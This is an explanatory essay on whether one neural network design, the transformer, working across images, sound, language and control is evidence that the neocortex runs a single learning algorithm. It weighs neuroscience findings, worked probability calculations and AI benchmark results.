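# Does one neural network design for images, sound, language and control show that the cortex runs one algorithm?

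## The uniform cortex hypothesis and what "the same algorithm" can mean

The neocortex is the folded, layered sheet of tissue that covers most of the human brain. Some areas deal with vision, others with hearing, touch, movement, language or planning. Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that these areas run more or less the same algorithm and differ mainly in their inputs, outputs and settings. The idea dates from the 1970s, and neuroscientists have argued about it ever since. One artificial neural network design, the transformer, now handles images, sound, text and robot control with few changes, and some researchers take this as evidence that the cortex also uses one learning algorithm. The strength of that evidence depends greatly on what "the same algorithm" means, both for the cortex and for the network.

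### Mountcastle's proposal

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, lowered electrodes into the part of the cat's cortex that handles touch. Cells directly above and below one another tended to respond to the same kind of stimulation at the same spot on the body. Mountcastle called such a vertical group a column. In 1978 he suggested that, because cortical areas look alike, the modules in all of them might do qualitatively the same processing, and an area might be visual or motor because of what it connects to. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes him as writing that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". If he was right, working out the local circuit in one area would also reveal something about how every other area works.

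Mountcastle added that this had nothing to do with equipotentiality, Karl Lashley's older idea that one part of the cortex can stand in for another. Two areas could do the same kind of processing and still be unable to take over each other's functions in an adult, because each has spent years adapting to its own inputs.

Haueis (2016), in *The life of the cortical column*, cites as anatomical support a count that found about 110 neurons in each small cylinder of tissue, whichever cortical area it came from. But Haueis also notes that most neuroscientists today would dispute that the cortex consists of uniform vertical columns of cells. The cortex could still run one algorithm throughout without being divided into neat columns, but the hypothesis loses the unit that Mountcastle thought did the processing.

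The word "algorithm" came later, from Jeff Hawkins's 2004 book *On Intelligence*. Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle had claimed only a similar processing function. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012) calls the strong version the "single algorithm hypothesis", which holds that one fundamental algorithm underlies all or most cortical computations and that many copies of it run at once on different inputs. Nobody has yet said convincingly what that algorithm is. *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning* (2017), which defends the idea, concedes that this is part of why it remains controversial. The paper's other reason is that it is hard to imagine any single function that would serve both the senses and thought.

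### Ferrets, Braille and how to read them

People usually cite evidence from brains with unusual inputs. In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur's group diverted fibres from the eye into the part of the thalamus (a relay station below the cortex) that normally feeds auditory cortex. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that the auditory cortex of these animals developed patches of cells tuned to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does. von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, trained such ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The animals still recognised a light as a light after the experimenters destroyed the normal visual route, but lost this ability when the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed as well. In humans, Sadato,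 Pascual-Leone and Grafman (1996), in *Activation of the primary visual cortex by Braille reading in blind subjects*, found activity in visual cortex when blind people read Braille. Sadato (1998) reports that magnetic pulses over the back of the head, which briefly disrupt the tissue beneath, made people who had lost their sight early misread Braille letters but had no such effect on sighted people. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes a blind expert reader who completely lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged the visual areas on both sides.

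All this fits a general-purpose cortex that processes whatever input it receives. It also fits a rival reading, which Zhu (2020), in *How uniform is the neocortex?*, explains by analogy with stem cells. Stem cells start out very similar and specialise according to where they are. Cortical areas might likewise carry a set of built-in programs, one for visual data, another for auditory data and so on, and the input might only trigger the right one. On that reading, the ferret's auditory cortex switched on a visual program that had already evolved, and the experiment provides little evidence about general-purpose learning. Braille is harder to explain this way, as are Go and other skills too recent for a dedicated program to have evolved. Defenders of built-in programs have to argue that such skills combine older specialised abilities. Zhu, who favours uniformity, grants that this is possible.

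Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, develop the rival view in more detail. (Two years earlier, Dean had argued for a single algorithm, with qualifications.) They suggest that the cortex contains various building blocks, such as circuits in sensory areas that recognise patterns and circuits in prefrontal cortex that tie a placeholder like "subject" to a particular word. Genes could guide the final stage of wiring differently in each area while the tissue still looked uniform under the microscope. Their main caveat about the ferret experiments is that they swapped one primary sensory area for another, and those areas are the most likely to share a design anyway. As of 2014, they knew of no published success in routing visual input to a very different area, such as prefrontal cortex.

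Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, raise a different objection. They argue that an area never acquires a new kind of function, and that apparent takeovers only strengthen capacities it already had. The ferrets only had to detect a light, which did not require the newly formed orientation map. In blind people, most of the non-visual activity is in higher visual areas, which also handle some touch and sound in sighted people. The speed of the effect supports their view, because it can appear within a week, which seems very little time to grow new long-range wiring. In *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, after sighted people had worn a blindfold for five days, magnetic pulses over visual cortex disrupted their Braille reading. The effect was gone a day after the blindfold came off. *How learning to read Braille in visual and tactile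 domains reorganizes the sighted brain* (2025) found extra activity in a visual area within the first week of lessons, in sighted adults who wore no blindfold.

This objection is still compatible with some uniformity. Makin and Krakauer explain the ferret results by supposing that primary auditory and primary visual cortex already perform a similar operation on whatever input they get, as Sur's group had also concluded. The rewiring work therefore gives fair support to the idea that the primary sensory areas share an operation, but almost none to the idea that this operation extends to planning or language.

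### Three things the cortex might share

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone whether the brain might rely on a small number of basic algorithms. The reply, in Marblestone and Karnofsky (2016), *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky*, separates three claims that tend to run together:

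- **Common computation.** All areas process their data in the same way in real time.
- **Common learning rule.** Data and training signals shape the circuits in the same way everywhere, whatever the circuits end up computing.
- **Common communication interface.** Areas exchange signals in a shared format, while their circuits, learning rules and computations may all be specialised.

Marblestone ranks these in increasing order of plausibility, so the claim closest to Mountcastle's words comes out as the least likely.

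A simple example shows how much the first two can differ. Take a unit with two inputs, a and b, and the output w₁a + w₂b. After each example, its learning rule changes each weight by a small constant times the error times that weight's input. Trained on examples where the right answer is a + b, the unit settles at weights of 1 and 1. An identical unit trained on a − b settles at 1 and −1. The same learning rule has produced an adder and a subtractor. Whether they perform the same computation depends on how much detail the description includes, since both form a weighted sum but they give different outputs for the same inputs. Much of the disagreement about uniformity is of this kind, in that people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to call two things the same.

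Marblestone's own guess in 2016 was that the brain uses a powerful, fairly generic learning rule, something like a biological version of the method that trains artificial networks, and applies it to many tasks by generating different training signals for different areas. He also thought that a "small" number of algorithms might mean twenty or thirty across the whole brain, since the hippocampus, the basal ganglia and other structures outside the neocortex have their own functions.

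### What two networks can share

Artificial networks need a similar list with finer divisions. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical AI built on brain-like principles, draws most of these distinctions for the cortex in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026). The last column below follows his version of uniformity.

| | In a network | Rough counterpart in the cortex | Same in every area? |
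|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The fixed layout: layers and how they connect | The innate wiring plan | Broadly, with local variations |
| Learning rule | The procedure that changes the weights, such as gradient descent | The rules by which synapses strengthen and weaken | Yes |
| Objective | The quantity that training tries to improve | The training signals an area receives | Can differ |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the size of each learning step | Learning speeds, sensitive periods | Can differ |
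| Weights | The adjustable numbers that training sets | The strengths of individual synapses | No |

Visual and auditory cortex have separate synapses, and neither Mountcastle nor Byrnes assumes that those synapses match. The closest artificial parallel to a uniform cortex is therefore a pair of networks with the same architecture and learning rule, one trained on images and one on sound, which end up with entirely different weights. A single network that handles both with one set of weights does more than the hypothesis requires of the brain. If it turns out to need partly separate weights for each modality (kind of input or output), that would not count against the hypothesis.

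The rows marked "can differ" create a problem for the hypothesis. If settings, training signals and wiring can vary enough, almost any two areas could count as variants of one algorithm, and the hypothesis would be empty. Byrnes offers two checks. The first is whether a researcher who really understood one area would be well on the way to understanding any other. The second is whether intermediate forms exist. The older, three-layered cortex shades gradually into the six-layered neocortex, with working tissue at every stage, whereas no series of useful programs leads from a sorting algorithm to a solver for logic puzzles. This suggests a shared algorithm, but gradual change in visible anatomy can't rule out the hidden differences in fine wiring that Marcus and colleagues have in mind. They report that the main excitatory cells of prefrontal cortex carry up to 23 times as many dendritic spines,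 the small protrusions that receive signals, as those of primary visual cortex. That could be a large difference in a setting or a sign of a different algorithm, and the number alone can't show which.

Byrnes uses "learning from scratch" to describe a system that starts with no useful outputs and becomes useful only by learning within its lifetime. Such a system is not a blank slate, because it still has an innate learning rule, layout and settings. These give it an inductive bias, which is a tendency to favor some patterns over others before it has seen any data.

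### How a transformer works

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate text. It operates on a sequence of vectors, a vector being simply a list of numbers. Each unit of the sequence is a token, and the input stage is everything that turns raw data into tokens: the tokenizer or encoder, the size of the pieces, and the code that marks their positions. Suppose the network works with vectors of 768 numbers. Designers have several options for each modality, and these are typical ones:

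- **A word piece.** A tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed list of perhaps 50,000. Piece number 4,071 fetches row 4,071 of a learned table, and that row of 768 numbers is the vector.
- **An image patch.** A square of 16 by 16 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is already a list of 768 numbers. The network multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get the vector.
- **A slice of spectrogram.** A spectrogram is a grid that records how strong each band of frequencies is at each moment. A slice of ten milliseconds with 128 bands is a list of 128 numbers, and a learned matrix stretches it to 768.
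- **A motor command.** Say a robot's joint should move by 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Split the scale into 256 equal bins, numbered from 0, and the command lands in bin 166. From there it works like a word piece: row 166 of a learned table supplies the vector.

From here on, the same operations apply to all four.

The next step is to add information about the order of the tokens, because attention, the operation that follows, does not depend on their order. If the tokens are shuffled, attention produces the same vectors in the shuffled order. A common solution is to add to each token's vector a second vector that encodes the token's position, which is a place in the sentence for a word piece or a row and column for an image patch.

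Attention then lets each token draw information from the others. Three learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The network compares one token's query with every token's key, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it mixes in. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and with d as the length of a key, the formula is

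Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. (These weights are fresh for every input, unlike the learned weights in the table above.)

Suppose a model processes the three tokens "the", "dog" and "barked", with keys of length 4. The query for "barked" is (2, 0, 1, 0), and the keys are (0, 1, 0, 1) for "the", (2, 1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0, 2, 1) for "barked". Multiplying the query with each key, number by number, and adding up the products gives scores of 0, 4 and 2. Dividing these by √4 = 2 gives 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by the total, 11.11, gives attention weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the three values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), the result for "barked" is roughly (3.3, 9.1), most of it from "dog".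 The calculation would be the same for three patches of a photograph, because nothing in the arithmetic refers to language.

A real network runs many such attention operations side by side, each with its own matrices, and adds their combined result to the vector already at each position. Each vector then passes separately through a small per-position network, which multiplies it by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The network adds this output to the vector too. Attention and the per-position network make up one layer, and a large transformer stacks dozens of layers. Every position within a layer uses the same learned weights, but each layer has its own, so the layers use the same formula to compute different things, like the adder and the subtractor.

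An output stage converts the final vectors into the form of output used for the task. For text, a matrix gives each of the 50,000 word pieces a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next piece. For a robot, the same step can give probabilities over the 256 bins, and the chosen bin is converted back into a movement. Training compares the output with the right answer, and gradient descent adjusts all the learned weights, including those of the input stage, to reduce the error.

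The middle of a transformer has a weaker inductive bias towards any one modality than earlier designs had. A convolutional network, the older standard for images, first processes small neighbourhoods of pixels and applies the same detector everywhere, which suits images better than many other kinds of data. In a transformer, any token can draw on any other from the first layer. But the input stage brings back some of the bias. Cutting an image into square patches builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, and a spectrogram sorts sound by frequency, much as the inner ear does before any signal reaches the cortex.

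## The argument from one network design to one cortical algorithm

The argument originally ran from the brain to AI, as advice from brain science to engineers. Many early AI researchers agreed with Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field at MIT, that a mind is a "society" of thousands of simple agents. Engineers who believed this expected to build separate modules for language, speech and so on, and then make them work together. In a magazine profile quoted in The Dish's *Algorithm Intelligence* (2013), the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng contrasts this daunting plan with a newer theory that human intelligence comes from a single algorithm.

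Ng called the theory the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. According to *Even when contrarians win, they lose*, he credited Jeff Hawkins with publicising it, and it prompted him as a young researcher to move towards work that might lead to general AI. The theory is attractive because finding one algorithm is a much smaller job than building thousands of modules.

In 2012, Dean and colleagues at Google supported the idea that the cortex runs a single algorithm. They were most confident about the primary sensory areas, which seem to follow similar principles. Where other areas follow different principles, they thought a regular layout would still be useful, because evolution can easily enlarge a repeating structure, much as it scales up body plans. This weakens the usual argument from anatomy. Areas could look alike only because repetition makes cortex easy to enlarge, whatever algorithms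 they run.

### From machine to brain

By 2015 neural networks led the benchmarks in vision and speech recognition and had learned to play Atari games. That year Jacob Cannell published *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* on the forum LessWrong. Cannell argued that the brain starts out with little more than learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and learns everything else. The opposing view, evolved modularity, was made popular by the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. They see the mind as a collection of specialised programs that evolved for particular jobs, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. Most of Cannell's evidence came from neuroscience, including the rewired ferrets. Deep learning was only "additional indirect support". Its successes came from simple learning algorithms running on fast hardware,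 and Cannell thought the brain worked in roughly the same way.

Cannell points out that AI once supported the opposite view. In the 1990s, neural networks worked only on small problems. HMAX, a model of biological vision from the end of that decade, had a fixed hierarchy of modules, many of which used features its designers had set in advance. Anyone reasoning from machines to brains in 1998 would have concluded that the cortex was full of innate, specialised circuits. The same reasoning now leads to a different conclusion only because the engineering has changed, which is a good reason to be careful with it.

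In *How uniform is the neocortex?* (2020), Alex Zhu recalls guessing, before learning about deep learning, that recognising an image, saying a sentence and judging a Go board might need quite different and very complicated machinery. Then one general method, training a neural network on huge amounts of data by gradient descent, reached or passed human level in image classification, speech synthesis and Go. Go surprised Zhu most because, unlike seeing or hearing, an expert's feel for a position condenses a lot of strategy and can reverse when one stone moves.

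One could object that Go programs don't rely on anything like intuition alone, because they also calculate many moves ahead. Zhu answers with Elo ratings, which are higher for stronger players. The network in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055 without any lookahead. An earlier version of AlphaGo, which did look ahead and had beaten the European champion 5–0, was rated 3,144.

Zhu's "single general method" was a learning rule plus a toolkit of several architectures. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, made the claim about a single architecture a little later, in a December 2021 Twitter thread on the spread of the transformer. He recalled that ten years earlier, vision, speech, language and reinforcement learning had been separate fields with separate methods. Now, he wrote, they all used nearly the same network and differed mainly in their data and in how they turned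 their problems into sequences of vectors and back. He added that the neocortex looks highly uniform too, and that evolution had perhaps happened to produce a similarly powerful architecture and repeated it across the cortex with small variations.

Byrnes uses transformers more narrowly, to answer sceptics who ask how one algorithm could do all the jobs of the adult cortex. Byrnes replies that a system that learns from scratch can end up doing very different things if it gets different data and training signals, as transformers do. This removes an objection to uniformity but gives little direct support for it. Byrnes's confidence in uniformity comes mainly from having assumed it for years while trying to explain facts about neuroscience and psychology, and finding that the explanations kept working.

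### Existence, parsimony and convergence

These writers are making at least three arguments, and they differ a lot in strength.

The existence argument assumes only that general learners are possible. Zhu writes that deep learning provides evidence "that general learning algorithms exist at all", which makes it more likely that the cortex runs one. Zhu does not claim that the cortex does what artificial networks do. Byrnes's answer to the sceptic also assumes only that general learning algorithms exist.

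Zhu and Cannell next argue from parsimony. If one learner is enough for many kinds of task, it is simpler to suppose that the cortex has one than that it has dozens. Zhu thinks this holds only as far as the networks' "artificial intuition" resembles human intuition. Zhu expects a deep resemblance but notes that experts disagree. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, has denied that deep learning is capable of real perception.

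Simplicity alone doesn't make an explanation likely, so it helps to have a reason why evolution would favor simple designs. Cannell suggests that it would because cells use energy every time they copy an extra bit of genetic code, and because simple designs are exponentially easier for evolution to find. The genome also can't specify each of the roughly 200 million neurons in human primary visual cortex individually, so it has to rely on rules that repeat. Cannell admits that these considerations are hard to quantify.

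Marcus and colleagues have a good reply to the argument that the genome is too small to encode many different circuits. Evolution often builds complexity by duplicating something that works, and the copies then diverge. A second version of a circuit might therefore need only a few genetic changes. The genome's small size is a strong argument against its specifying every synapse, but a much weaker one against its encoding ten or twenty variants of a basic circuit.

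Karpathy suggests that evolution and engineers searched separately and converged on the same thing. If that were right, it would be evidence about which algorithm the cortex runs, as well as about whether there is only one. But the two searches were not independent. Neural networks borrowed their basic idea from neurons, and Ng went looking for general learning methods partly because of a theory about the cortex. If engineers look for a single algorithm because of ideas from brain science, their success still shows that such an algorithm exists, but the coincidence is less impressive. Engineers also had reasons to settle on one design, such as the economics of graphics chips, that did not apply to evolution.

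It is also unclear what the two searches have both found. Engineers train transformers with backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. Byrnes says it is widely accepted that biological neurons can't do this as such, although researchers have proposed many substitutes. Anything both searches found must therefore be more abstract than the transformer, perhaps "a large network that learns to predict its inputs", and a match is less remarkable when the description is that general.

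### An illustrative calculation

Some arithmetic shows how much the existence argument can support. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Let U be the claim that the cortex is uniform, G the claim that general learners exist, and S the observation that AI succeeds across modalities. Suppose that:

- U has a prior probability of 0.3.
- If U is true then G is true, since a uniform cortex that handles both vision and language is itself a general learner.
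- S has a probability of 0.9 if general learners exist and 0.05 if they don't.

The remaining number is the probability that general learners exist if the cortex is not uniform. Call it q, and start with q = 0.5. Then

P(S given U) = 0.9

P(S given not U) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475

The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.475, or about 1.9, so success across modalities is nearly twice as probable if the cortex is uniform. The prior odds on U are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.9 gives odds of 0.81, which is a probability of 0.45. Other values of q give quite different results:

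| Chance that general learners exist if the cortex is not uniform (q) | Chance of AI's success if the cortex is not uniform | Likelihood ratio | Probability of uniformity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 6.7 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.858 | 1.05 | 0.31 |

So how much the evidence should change someone's view depends on how surprising they found general learners. Someone like Zhu, who had expected each kind of intuition to need its own machinery, should update a lot, while someone who had always assumed that a big enough network could learn almost anything should hardly update at all.

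The likelihood ratio also can't exceed 1/q, because S is evidence about the cortex only through G. With q = 0.5, the ratio can't exceed 2 and the probability of uniformity can't exceed 0.46, however many more modalities transformers learn to handle. In the middle row, AI's success already raises the probability that general learners exist from 0.65 to 0.97, so further successes can add very little. Other kinds of evidence, such as evidence about how the networks work or what the cortical tissue does, could still change the estimate.

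A believer in convergence would replace G with a stronger claim, that general learners are easy to find. This changes two numbers. If general learners are easy to find, evolution probably found one too, so a patchwork cortex would be unlikely, as in the top row. But engineers have enormous amounts of data and computing power, and they might well succeed even if general learners are hard to find. If the chance of that is 0.4 rather than 0.05, P(S given not U) is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45, the ratio falls to 2, and the probability of uniformity drops from the top row's 0.74 back to 0.46. A stronger argument from convergence would need evidence that general learners turn up without so much data and computing power.

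### Is the inference a fallacy?

*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) puts arguments from networks to brains into formal logic and finds a recurring mistake. It mainly addresses a slightly different inference, in which researchers find that a network's activity correlates with brain scans and conclude that the network does what the brain does. The correct conditional is that if a model does what people do, it should correlate with data from people. Concluding from the correlation that the model is right reverses this conditional, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

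Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* illustrates the fallacy of affirming the consequent with Socrates, who is always in a foul mood when he gets up early. If he is in a foul mood, it doesn't follow that he got up early, because something else may have caused it. Anyone who offers the argument about the cortex as a proof makes the same mistake. They reason that if the cortex is uniform, general learners exist, and then conclude from the existence of general learners that the cortex is uniform.

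This criticism holds for a deductive argument, but none of the writers above needs one. Most reasoning about the world is inductive, as Bayesian Spectacles also notes, and a foul mood does make it more likely that Socrates had an early start if he is more cheerful on days without one. The calculation above has the same form. It is also an abduction, an inference to the best available explanation, and Guest and Martin accept that abduction has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. They doubt that the field has good explanations to choose between yet. That doubt seems fair here, because nobody has identified either the single algorithm or the collection of algorithms being compared.

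Guest and Martin's other main point is about multiple realizability, which means that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They imagine two mantelpiece clocks that look identical from the outside, one run by clockwork and the other by a microchip. You can't reliably learn how one works by opening the other. It would be silly to conclude that the digital clock needs winding because the clockwork one does and both show the time.

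Multiple realizability is a reason to choose a high q in the calculation. If a patchwork of specialised circuits could also produce human abilities, and general learners could exist whether or not the brain is one, then AI's success is nearly as likely on either view of the cortex. The inference is therefore weak but not invalid. Multiple realizability weakens the existence argument least, because a digital clock still shows that a clock can work without gears.

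The same point is a problem for one of Cannell's arguments. Cannell reports that a wide variety of learning algorithms reproduce features of sensory cortex when trained on suitable data, and calls this a computational proof of the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis. But if many algorithms produce the same features, those features depend largely on the data, and two cortical areas could share them while running different algorithms.

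Whether an analogy is safe depends on facts about the things compared. Guest and Martin borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. You can generalise from the melting point of one sample of a chemical element to all samples, because they are the same substance, but you can't do this with a piece of wax, because "wax" covers various substances. Proponents of convergence in effect assume that general learners are alike in the way samples of an element are. They could be right, but the success of one more transformer won't establish that.

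### A cortex of many circuits

In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) made the best-known recent case against a single canonical circuit. They wrote that after nearly four decades, neuroscientists still did not agree on whether such a circuit exists, either anatomically or functionally. They added that deep learning worked well for classifying speech and images but had made little progress in reasoning and understanding language.

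Large language models have since overturned that last point. Marcus and colleagues were also reasoning from machines to brains. With q = 0.5 and the other invented numbers above, a failure of AI to generalise would have lowered the probability of uniformity from 0.3 to about 0.08. Anyone who would have accepted that drop has to accept some rise when AI does generalise, even if it is smaller.

Researchers who favour the analogy can be just as selective. Guest and Martin complain that neuroscientists count a network's matches with human data in its favour but don't count the mismatches against it. Changes to a photograph too small for people to see can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers usually respond to such errors by saying that the network needs different training or a better design, and rarely that it was the wrong kind of model.

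The positive proposal in Marcus and colleagues does not depend on AI. They list ten kinds of computation that the cortex might need, with candidate circuits and locations for each. The list includes:

- classifying what the eye sees at a glance
- holding information in working memory
- putting events in sequence
- routing information from one area to another
- gain control, which keeps signals within a usable range
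- variable binding, which ties a placeholder to a particular value

They compare this to the basic instructions of a microprocessor and stress that the list is preliminary.

A list of different computations challenges the idea that all cortical areas compute the same thing, but it is much weaker evidence against a shared learning rule. In a transformer, the attention formula routes information between positions according to their content, and its softmax step divides each score by a total, which is a form of gain control. That formula covers two of the ten items on the list, both of which Marcus and colleagues mark as common to many cortical areas. A network that writes coherent sentences must also keep track of which noun is the subject, and no engineer wired that in. Training can therefore produce at least some of the listed operations inside a uniform design. The cortex may not acquire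 them the same way, but the variety of operations is not in itself evidence of varied innate circuits.

The anatomical part of their case is harder to answer with evidence from AI. In motor cortex the dominant local connections run downwards, from layer 2 to layer 5, whereas primary sensory areas have prominent connections that run upwards from layer 4. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly with repeated use, but some in frontal cortex strengthen, which may help keep activity going after a stimulus has gone. One type of inhibitory cell makes up about three quarters of all inhibitory cells in primary visual cortex, while a different type is the most common in prefrontal cortex.

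As with the dendritic spines, these differences could be different settings of one algorithm or signs of different algorithms. The success of transformers can't settle which, because it gives no information about what a cortical synapse does. At most it makes a single algorithm easier to believe in, by showing that a system doesn't need a different innate circuit for each job.

### Why one learner can serve many domains

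One mathematical objection to a general learner comes from the "no free lunch" theorems. In one of these, from the 1990s, David Wolpert proved that every learner gets exactly 50 per cent of unseen cases right, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems. People have often cited these theorems to argue that each kind of problem needs its own inductive bias. If so, one algorithm for vision, language and movement looks like a poor design for a brain.

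A small case shows why the theorem is true. A learner sees three binary digits and has to predict the fourth. Of the 16 possible four-digit sequences, two begin with 0, 0, 0, and one of these ends in 0 and the other in 1. If all 16 sequences are equally likely, the learner will be right half the time whatever it guesses, and the same applies after any other three digits.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues reject the assumption that all sequences are equally likely. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A typical random string has no program much shorter than itself, and at most about one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter. An average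 over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

Goldblum and colleagues use compression to connect this to learning. If a model predicts labels better than chance, one can use its predictions to store the labels in fewer bits. The total storage needed is the size of the model plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Random labels don't compress, so with enough data no model of limited size can predict them appreciably better than chance. Real datasets do compress, so they belong to the small, structured subset of all possible problems where learning can work.

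The paper argues that one bias, a general preference for simple patterns, provides much of what a learner needs across many structured domains, and that neural networks have this bias. In one experiment, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as advert clicks and flight delays and turned each row into a small image, with one pixel for each column. They then trained a convolutional network on these images. It predicted well, even though the tables had none of the local patterns that suit such a network. A mathematical bound on the network's error, based only on the simplicity of its solution, came close to the actual error, so a preference for simplicity could account for nearly all of the network's success.

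Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a transformer that OpenAI had trained on text, on number sequences generated from short arithmetic formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula needed to generate it got longer, and this bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model.

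The preference could have come from the training text, so they also tested untrained versions of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights. They had it generate binary sequences of length 10 and measured complexity by the length of the repeating block, so 0, 0, 0 has complexity 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1 has complexity 2. The untrained networks also produced simple sequences far more often than chance would, so part of the preference comes from the architecture, although training made it stronger.

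This answers the objection that mathematics rules out a general cortical learner. It also fits Byrnes's intuition that the brain's learning algorithms should be fairly simple, because they have to exploit very broad regularities: patterns recur, they are often local in time and space, and things are made of other things. A learner with biases like these could in principle start from ordinary experience and come to understand quantum mechanics. Byrnes finds it hard to see how a collection of special-purpose parts could do that, since nothing in our ancestors' environment resembled quantum mechanics.

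The result has mixed consequences for the argument from AI, though. If a mild preference for simplicity is enough to make a learner general, then general learners are not very surprising, whatever the cortex is like. In that case q is high, and AI's success should raise the probability of uniformity only slightly. But evolution could also have produced a general learner fairly easily, which is a reason to start with a higher prior for uniformity. How the two effects balance is a matter of judgement, but the explanation for AI's success may support uniformity more than the success itself does.

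The convolutional network in the flight-delay experiment was designed for images, yet it handled a completely different kind of data. A patch of cortex that handles an unfamiliar input might likewise be specialized but flexible, so its performance on that input would not show that it had the same design as every other patch.

The transformer's generality also has limits. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation on each input, and Goldblum and colleagues point out that this prevents it from carrying out many simple algorithms, including some that involve recursion. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but does not remove the limit entirely. A more general learner than the transformer must therefore be possible, and a cortex that can work on a problem for as long as it needs to would differ from the transformer in an important way.

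Specialised biases also still matter when data is scarce. Researchers compared GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, with a much larger vision transformer, and found that the convolutional network did considerably better on small image collections while the transformer did better on a large one. They then combined the two into a single learner, with a penalty that made it rely on the convolutional network unless the data clearly favoured the transformer. This learner did well at both scales. The penalty worked because the researchers already knew which network was the better starting point for small collections. In the cortex, that knowledge would have to come from evolution, either as one mild preference that suits every area or as a different preference for each.

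## Demonstrations across modalities, and rival designs that match the transformer

Karpathy claimed in 2021 that vision, speech, language and control had come to use nearly the same network. Some of the systems behind that claim, and some that followed, reuse only the layout of a text transformer. Others also reuse the objective, and a few handle everything with one set of weights. A uniform cortex would need a common learning rule and a broadly common layout, but not common weights, so each demonstration's relevance to the cortex depends on which of these it kept the same.

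### Images, sound and control, 2020–2021

In 2020 convolutional networks still dominated image recognition. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, fed image patches to a standard text transformer with as few changes as possible. They copied the layer sizes of two of their three models from BERT, a language model. They trained the largest version of this Vision Transformer, with 632 million weights, on 303 million labelled images from a private Google collection. After further training on ImageNet, the usual benchmark, it sorted 88.55% of photographs into the correct one of 1,000 categories.

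The team also compared a smaller version with a convolutional network trained on the same 303 million images, which shows more clearly how much of this was due to the design. The transformer scored 87.76% and the convolutional network 87.54%. The transformer used about a fifteenth of the computing time, though Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that training schedules and other choices also affect such figures. Transformers, which had to learn even which patches were neighbours, scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size when trained only on ImageNet's own 1.3 million images.

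In *AST*, Gong, Chung and Glass (2021) applied the same kind of network to sound by cutting spectrograms into patches as if they were photographs. They tested their Audio Spectrogram Transformer on AudioSet, a benchmark in which the model must label ten-second YouTube clips with any of 527 sounds. A score of 1 means that for every sound, the model ranks all the clips that contain it above all those that don't. A single network scored 0.459, compared with 0.444 for the best earlier system, which mixed convolution with attention. A combination of six networks scored 0.485, compared with 0.474 for a combination of the earlier networks.

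But the network's initial weights came from a transformer that had already learned to classify photographs, partly by copying a convolutional network. The earlier system also started from weights trained on photographs, so the comparison between the two is fair. With random initial weights, the score fell from 0.459 to 0.366 even with about two million training clips, and from 0.347 to 0.148 with about 1% of them. Weights learned from photographs therefore helped a lot with sound. A uniform cortex wouldn't need to share weights between vision and hearing, but its one design would need to learn hearing from sound alone, which this network did much less well.

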